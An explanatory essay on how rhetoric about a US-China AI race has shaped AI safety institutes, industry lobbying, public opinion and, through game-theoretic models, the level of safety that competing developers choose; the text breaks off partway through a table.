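# How the rhetoric of an AI race changes safety institutions at home and competition abroad

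## What race rhetoric is and how a safety institution can change

In November 2023 the United States announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small government office to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The government has since renamed it twice, and neither new name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), contains the word "safety".

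An AI safety institute is a public body that examines frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and tells its government what it finds. Britain and the United States created the first two in the week of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain turned an existing task force into the UK AISI, and the United States placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Other countries followed. These institutes are one kind of safety institution, a public body that tests, advises on or regulates a dangerous technology. Nuclear regulators are an older kind.

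While governments were setting up these offices, many of them were also describing AI as a race. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the official American term for AI of every kind since 29 September 2026, and does not imply greater ability.) How such language affects safety offices is a causal question, and it requires some definitions first.

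### Competition, belief and talk

Race rhetoric is public language that presents a technology as a contest between nations that one side must win. A measurement such as "Chinese models have improved quickly" or an ambition such as "we want to be good at AI" becomes race rhetoric when the speaker adds that a rival nation is after the same prize and that only one of them can have it. An especially clear example is President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Some speakers liken AI to the space race. *Against the new space race* describes this version as a contest in which one country wins and reaps the major benefits while the rest stay behind.

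An actual race, the belief that there is one, and public talk of one can each exist without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing. Rendall and colleagues looked for signs of an actual race to superintelligence between the United States and China and did not find the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 go to China under certain conditions, which is odd behaviour for a government that thinks everything depends on staying ahead. They suspect that some of the people who describe a race are sincere and that others exaggerate the Chinese threat on purpose. Listeners can seldom tell from the speech which is which.

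Race rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw two in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), an early paper that weighed the risks of the rhetoric alongside those of an actual race: companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers, and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a different objection, that the rhetoric misidentifies the competitors. On this view, a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the current race is real but mostly among companies based in the United States.

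Talk of a race can also help to start one. Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the American story of a race takes hold.

### How talk becomes policy

The best-known account of how a claimed threat turns into policy comes from the study of international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

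Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the sequence. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or the head of a large company, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something with a legitimate claim to survive, such as the state, the economy or a national identity. The endangered thing is called the "referent object". An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the speaker gains room for measures that the ordinary rules would not have allowed, such as special powers or the suspension of civil rights. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has only made an attempt, called a "securitizing move".

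The size of a danger does not determine whether it is treated as an emergency. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet states have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The theory also does not imply that a securitized threat is imaginary, since a real danger can still need somebody to argue that it is an emergency.

In race rhetoric about AI, the speaker is typically a politician or chief executive, the threat is a rival country developing the technology first, and the thing to protect is the nation's security or form of government. The measure may be a crash programme. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work. More often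 the measure is an exemption from some rule. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, concludes that securitization largely drives the cold-war framing of AI, because officials and policy commentators treat the technology as a key to national security and ideological competition.

Many securitizing moves fail at the audience. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, as the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May, but the Senate took it out and it never became law. Both chambers had heard the same warning. (The ban sat inside an enormous budget bill, so a vote for the bill says little about what a member believed about China.)

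That last difficulty is a general one. Buzan and his co-authors held that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but they left acceptance vague, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, call the audience one of the least developed concepts in the original theory. They distinguish an audience's moral support from its formal mandate. Tony Blair had only the mandate when he went to war in Iraq in 2003, because Parliament voted yes while public opinion stayed unconvinced. They suggest that analysts look for the "enabling audience", whoever has the power to let the measure go ahead. For a safety institute that audience may be tiny, because a commerce secretary can rename an office with a press release, without a vote like the one Parliament held on Iraq.

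Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat. This is circular when the question is whether race rhetoric caused the change. If the renaming of an institute is the evidence that race rhetoric persuaded somebody, it can't also be the outcome that the rhetoric explains, so the persuasion has to be shown with separate evidence.

The original theory also requires exceptional measures, but most changes to a safety institute are ordinary administration, such as a new task list or a smaller budget. Balzacq and colleagues explain that later versions drop the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics and focus on how the image of a threat won assent for a particular policy. These later versions fit the subject better.

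Safety institutes arose partly through the same process. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) treats warnings of existential and systemic risk from AI as securitizing moves that brought political attention, authority and resources to the problem. Those warnings present the technology itself as the threat, while race rhetoric presents the threat as a rival who gets the technology first. Either can persuade a government to fund an AI testing office, but they give the testers different things to look for.

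### What can change in a safety institution

A safety institution can change in at least seven respects, and they do not always move together.

1. Name. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
2. Mandate, meaning the tasks and limits that a law, order or minister gives to the body. NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells the office to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tells the office to assess the state of international competition.
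3. Legal powers. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the label "high-risk" is a legal trigger: a system that carries it has to pass a conformity assessment before it can go on the market.
4. Budget. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the American office into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, and the money itself needs a separate vote.
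5. Staff and leadership. Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July 2026 after three months in the post, as the Taiwanese news site TechNews reported in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026).
6. Publication of findings. In the summer of 2026 CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An office that reported on foreign models and kept its findings on domestic ones to itself would have changed in an important way, even with the same staff running the same tests.
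7. Reporting line, or who the body answers to. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

The name is the easiest of these to see and probably the worst guide to the rest. When CAISI became CAISSI, the opening of its task list hardly changed. The version that SSTI, an American science-policy organisation, printed in 2025 starts with guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems". The current version starts with the same task but replaces "AI" with "SI".

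Even the earlier renaming, which dropped "safety" from the name, drew opposite readings. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), a notice from the advocacy group ARI, carried a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Both wrote within about a month of the announcement, when there was hardly any work under the new name to compare with the old.

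An institution can also shrink while keeping its name. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, which broadly meant recent hires. According to Rendall and colleagues, these included the majority of federal employees working on AI, including those working on AI safety. The American institute was little more than a year old, so it had few longer-serving staff. It kept the name AI Safety Institute until June.

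Names also mislead across borders. Guo and Zhang measured which words appear near "safety" more often than chance would predict in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The most strongly associated word was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American texts, and "stability" in the Chinese texts, where one word (*anquan*) covers both safety and security. Word patterns are weak evidence of what officials do, and the American sample includes an executive order by President Biden that his successor revoked. Still, the differences are a good reason to compare two institutes' tasks before comparing their names.

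### When race rhetoric deserves the blame

One of the seven items may change while politicians are talking about a race. Three tests help to decide whether the talk influenced it: the official reason for the change, its timing, and a comparison with countries or agencies exposed to the same talk.

The official reason for a change is the first evidence to examine. A minister who says that an office must change because China is catching up has put the race argument on record. But ministers sometimes give reasons that sound better than their real ones, so a stated reason is stronger evidence when the body's new tasks also reflect it.

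Race rhetoric has been around for so long that nearly every change to a safety institution comes after it, so the order of events alone can't show that the rhetoric caused the change. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were describing its growth in 2018. Abiri dates its hold over AI policy from 2022, and governments founded the first safety institutes a year later, so the rhetoric did not prevent their creation. Timing is useful evidence only when a change soon follows something datable, such as a particular speech, order or scare.

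Comparing agencies is the strongest test where it is possible. If race rhetoric weakens safety bodies, those that are exposed to more of it should change more, and agencies with no safety role should not be changing in the same way for some other reason. The switch from "AI" to "SI" in the autumn of 2026 fails this test. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), a body that promotes American technology exports, was relabelled in the same way, and a picture on its web page still has the description "National AI Center Building". Because the new vocabulary was applied to export promotion as well as safety testing, it is not evidence of the government's attitude to testing.

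The tests give a mixed answer on the planned move of the three CAISSI officials. A White House official attributed the move to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department and did not mention a race. Trump named an AI czar in the same month to coordinate efforts to maintain American leadership in the technology, which could suggest a link. But Reuters also reports that the commerce secretary had invited the two White House officials concerned to co-manage the office six months earlier, so the shift began well before the czar's appointment. The case for blaming race rhetoric is weak unless other testing bodies moved in the same direction.

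Whenever a safety institute changes, several explanations other than race rhetoric need checking. One is a change of governing party. New governments tend to rename what their predecessors built, and both founding institutes came under new governments when Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024 and Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Another is budget cuts. The dismissals of early 2025 targeted recent hires across the US federal government and threatened AI specialists whom a government determined to win a race would presumably want to keep, which counts against race rhetoric as the cause.

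The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of race rhetoric, because lobbyists use the rhetoric themselves. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the largest technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The rhetoric caused a concession if officials made it because they had come to believe in the race, regardless of who paid for the rhetoric, but not if the company would have won the same concession without mentioning China.

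Another possible cause is a general dislike of regulation, which is much older than AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance argued that too many rules could "kill a transformative industry" just as it was getting started. A politician could make that argument about almost any new industry, with or without a foreign rival. But Abiri notes that in the same speech Vance warned of authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for military and surveillance purposes. When the two arguments appear together, the tests may not be able to distinguish between them. In that case, the evidence shows at most that race rhetoric helped to justify a change, not that it caused the change.

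## Who argues that AI is a race, and how the argument reached government

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that year, according to Transformer. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest equal to or above the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

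In April 2018, at a hearing on privacy, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind them. His prepared notes, which Abiri cites, included a similar argument against breaking up Facebook, which was that it would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook was using the race argument against regulation five years before any government had an AI safety institute.

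Palantir and Scale AI, defence contractors that sell AI to the military, used the race argument to press for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the large technology companies, recalls that when it examined the "arms race" story in 2019, the loudest voices came from the technology industry and the defence establishment.

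The argument gained an official platform with the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, with many members from industry. In 2021 it told the government that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, had worked at the commission. Because of his role and the match between the controls and the recommendation, this is one of the better-documented cases of the argument turning into policy. The controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots did not cause them.

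Transformer is not a neutral source. Its article aims to show that the technology industry persuaded Washington that AI is a race, and it draws on *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and the article's own author. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's China policy. The article's dates and quotations are easy to check, but its judgements about motive need more caution.

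### One premise, two policies

After ChatGPT's release, three ideas spread among Biden's officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, even a small lead is enormously valuable, and chips are the obvious thing to deny a rival, because training the largest models takes vast numbers of them. In January 2025, Axios reported, as quoted in Transformer, that Biden's senior officials steered all their conversations back to China and had designed each step to stop it from reaching AGI first. Yet the same administration had founded the AI Safety Institute to test American models.

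On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to American ones. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 can hardly have caused a decision made on the day it came out, so Sacks was using it to justify a step already taken.

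Trump's team still treated AI as a race but redefined winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not the finish line, there is less reason to deny China chips, and for David Sacks winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, selling American chips abroad, even to China, helps the US win the race. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed, but the Biden administration had taken the opposite view. Phenomenal World (2025) adds a commercial explanation, that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the export controls. It also judges the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

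The new version of the argument became official policy in July 2025. The White House page for the *AI Action Plan* begins: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The next sentence says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "economic and security benefits", without mentioning who builds AGI first. The plan's introduction, as The Hill quotes it, calls the benefits "economic and military" and then makes a comparison with winning the space race. At the launch, Sacks said that the United States had to win "to remain the leading economic and military power", in a statement that Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reprinted.

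The Biden and Trump administrations both believed in the race but reached nearly opposite conclusions about chips and safety rules. That belief can't explain either policy without other factors, such as what officials thought about AGI or which companies they listened to. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, favoured strict chip controls and was close to the Biden view. Several of Trump's technology appointees came from investors and companies that wanted looser rules and wider sales. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the science adviser Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

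### What companies asked for

The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The government soon invited proposals for its Action Plan, and the replies that companies sent in March 2025 show what they hoped to gain from the argument.

OpenAI (2025) opened its submission by describing the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that every proposal invoked the country. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted works regardless of the law, so American developers needed the freedom to do the same. It also listed American states' AI laws among China's "strategic advantages", since they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese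 ones. This argument has some substance, because a domestic rule can slow domestic firms without affecting a foreign competitor, at least where the competitor does not sell in the same market.

OpenAI also suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies would work with it voluntarily and in return receive protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. The office would compare American AI with that of adversaries and examine foreign models for back doors. The American office now makes voluntary agreements and assesses foreign competition, but this does not prove that officials took these ideas from OpenAI.

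Other submissions used the same premise with different emphasis. Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic endorsed American "dominance" and wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also used the race to argue for more government testing, asking that federal agencies have "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI #11*, found Anthropic's proposals thoughtful, if unambitious, and accused OpenAI of "full jingoism in the first paragraph".

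Companies also took the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race in 2025. Opponents of a California safety bill had warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who disagrees with David Sacks on this question, calls it an open secret in Washington that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

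Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential essay on the AI race in 2024. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Profiting from an argument doesn't make it wrong, and he may simply have invested according to his beliefs.

### The case that the race is real

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an authoritarian China that built powerful AI first "could surpass us economically and militarily". In the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he therefore recommended that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly, keep key chips from rivals, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting the coalition's terms. In 2023 he told Congress that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two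 or three years, but argued in the same testimony that an American pause would only hand AI's power to adversaries.

Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" predicts that even if Beijing is not racing now, the Communist Party will take AGI seriously once its importance becomes obvious, and says that the United States should be well ahead by then. Evidence that China is currently uninterested therefore does not refute the argument. The size of the stakes depends on a feedback process, described by Rendall and colleagues, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that nobody can close. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they think the early stages of this feedback may already be visible in the work that coding agents do at AI companies.

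Chinese leaders do talk about competition in AI. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping ordering officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI is a "strategic technology". The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

Chinese models have also caught up quickly. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, a figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. The figure is now old, and it measures the difference in scores, not how many months ahead American systems are. Still, the shrinking gap explains why OpenAI could tell the White House in March 2025 that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

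Some scholars go further and think racing might make the world safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection whose editors expect the race to intensify, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could improve strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that AGI might help monitor arms agreements and reduce the misjudgements that lead to war.

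### The case that it misreads China

The main objection is that China is competing to spread AI through its economy rather than to build AGI first. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, aims to get AI applications into ordinary industries to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI but commits China only to "explore development paths" towards it. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed every economy that adopted them, regardless of who had them first.

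Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time, and he finds the AI+ plan consistent with how officials imagined AI six years earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks adoption suits China because it has strong industry and plenty of specialised data, but few advanced chips.

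Public plans are imperfect evidence because a government could leave its real aims out of them, but spending is harder to hide. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, though a state AGI project would need an enormous amount of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near. Some Chinese chief executives, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, want to build AGI, but with far less money. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

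If Ng is right that China holds back from AGI partly because it lacks chips, it might behave differently with more of them, and Aschenbrenner would say this is a reason to keep the controls. The critics have good evidence about what Beijing is doing but much less about what it would do after a breakthrough. And if talk of a race can start one, as Ó hÉigeartaigh also fears in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), American policy will help determine whether Aschenbrenner's forecast comes true.

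This evidence is also much more damaging to Biden's version of the race than to Trump's. If winning means that the world runs on your technology, then a China that spreads AI through its industries and gives away excellent models is a serious competitor. But a contest for customers may not have a single winner, or a point after which the loser can never recover, because countries can buy from both sides or switch later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington came to hold a zero-sum view based on reaching AGI first. The Action Plan kept the language of that view after officials had dropped much of its reasoning.

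### What the argument assumes about safety

Someone can believe in the race and still want strict safety rules, as Biden's officials partly did. Abiri coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the further belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this belief in 2025 when he said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri sums up the strategy as "win first, tidy up later" and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

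1. **A durable lead.** The advantage from moving faster has to last long enough to be used. Abiri thinks it will not, because AI capabilities spread within months, and offers the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models as evidence.
2. **Costly rules.** Oversight has to slow developers down substantially, or removing it gains little time. Abiri holds that good rules often help innovation, though much of the research he cites on this concerns environmental regulation.
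3. **A net security gain.** Being ahead has to protect the country more than the missing safeguards endanger it. Abiri expects the reverse: more cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

The first assumption is weaker than politicians suggest, but Abiri's evidence does not refute it. Gaps closed quickly while humans were doing most of the research. If AI takes over that work, the leader might widen its lead, as Aschenbrenner expects. But that possibility makes the third assumption harder to defend. A short lead would be most valuable during a runaway process of self-improvement, but untested systems would also be most dangerous then, including to the country that built them.

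Abiri finds a comparable pattern in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license generative AI services in advance, and Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous" than the draft. But the regulators kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

### Whether the public accepts it

Most Americans consider U.S. leadership in AI at least somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025 rated its importance at six or more out of ten, and 37% gave it a ten. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" on whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, found less enthusiasm: 43% called American leadership extremely or very important,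 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to do so. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead.

Neither survey asked what people would give up for the lead. Polls that do ask get a different answer:

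| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Fox News, registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
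| Change Research, 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if the lead may go to China, or not | A majority for stricter rules |

Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded and that strongly advocates competing with China, so the sponsor is unlikely to have wanted this result. Balara (2025) reports that majorities in every group favoured caution in the Fox News poll. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it even when the question mentioned losing the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll in which respondents also put guardrails ahead of leading China, but its sponsor, a coalition of artists who want protection from AI, had an obvious interest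 in that answer.

The public seems to accept much of the case for containment but to reject the Regulation Sacrifice. In a Change Research survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, majorities wanted both to keep the American lead and to slow China down. An older poll of 1,040 Americans, reported in Time, found that 63% favoured making it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

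About 80% of respondents chose caution in both the Fox News poll, whose question mentioned China, and the Gallup poll, whose question did not. This doesn't show that mentioning China makes no difference, because the polls also differed in their wording, in whom they asked and in whether they offered "unsure" as an answer. Only an experiment that asks random groups the same question, with and without the mention of China, could isolate its effect.

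Few such experiments exist. The closest is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some respondents read one of three versions of a short news article, and a control group read none. The first version urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a National Security Council official. The second warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

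The article about staying ahead of China changed little. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking version also warned of war but had no clear effect, so the messenger or the wording may explain the result as much as the warning does. Respondents' answers to the two policy questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), which suggests they did not see the policies as opposites.

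The experiment is also limited because GovAI told all respondents, including the control group, that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". It compared different messages about a race, so it could not show how people respond when they first hear of one. It asked about weapons and cooperation, but not about safety rules at home. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to that subject, with an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed AI rules, but it did not vary the race message. It found that support for regulating AI was highest in Britain and in the two countries said to be racing, China and the United States.

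## Why believing in a race can lower the safety that developers choose

Most voters say they would accept slower AI in exchange for safer AI, but developers decide how long to test a model before release. Their decision depends partly on what they expect their competitors to do. Rendall and colleagues warn that striving to reach AGI first could start a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and regulation. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how this could happen, and the standard starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

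### A race between two teams

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each unit of safety slows a team by one unit, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

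Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with *e* = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing. Once it has chosen some level *s*, the rival has two options:

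- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the rival.
- It can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and overtake. It then succeeds with roughly that probability, so this option is worth about *s* − Δ.

The rival holds back as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Risk of disaster |
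|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

In all three cases the leader wins but would have preferred to be safer. It cuts safety because a rival would find it worthwhile to overtake a more careful leader.

### Where race rhetoric enters

Race rhetoric includes claims about both enmity and Δ. "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies that losing is terrible, which is a claim about enmity. OpenAI's statement that the American lead is "not wide and is narrowing" concerns Δ.

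The formula assumes that the teams know these facts, so using their beliefs instead extends the model. The extension is reasonable because developers can only act on what they believe. A leader that is 0.3 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead would choose *s* = 0.2 (with *e* = 0.5) and run an 80% risk, when it could have stayed in front with a 40% risk.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) discusses a real case of this kind of uncertainty. The United States pressed on with the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

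Enmity works less directly than it seems to. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but the *e* in Δ/*e* comes from the rival's decision about whether to overtake. If the two sides differ, the leader's own enmity drops out of the formula. American fear of China would then not, by itself, make a leading American developer less careful. What counts is how much Chinese developers would hate to lose, or how much the Americans think they would. Speeches in Washington could raise either. (When teams don't know each other's capabilities, a team's own enmity does lower its own safety.)

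The formula also supports the case for staying far ahead. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety, and a leader that believes it has such a lead has no reason to reduce safety. But the model fixes capability at the start, so the leader doesn't have to do anything to get its lead. A real country has to build its lead by moving fast or by holding its rival back, and holding a rival back may make it more hostile. If export controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised the rival's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

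A lead can also make the team behind more reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn more about a technology over time and can either wait or use it before they understand it. If the states are very hostile to each other and the trailing state is fairly capable, it uses the technology early for a chance to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the states are less hostile or the trailing state is weaker, it waits unless it catches up. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no such gamble because the team with the highest score always wins, so a team that is too far behind gains nothing by taking a risk.

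Race rhetoric also claims that coming first decides everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies how much a head start matters in a model of three labs racing through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and a head start improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline, the labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Halving the effect of a head start lengthens the period to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%, while doubling it shortens the period to under 15 months and raises the chance to 81%.

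These percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose how much a head start matters so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Labs that believe the winner takes all have more reason to hurry, even if that belief is wrong.

### A safety rule for one side or for both

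Armstrong and colleagues have no regulator in their model, but it is easy to add one. Take the case with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, and suppose that the leader's government sets a minimum level of safety:

| Rule | Who wins | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
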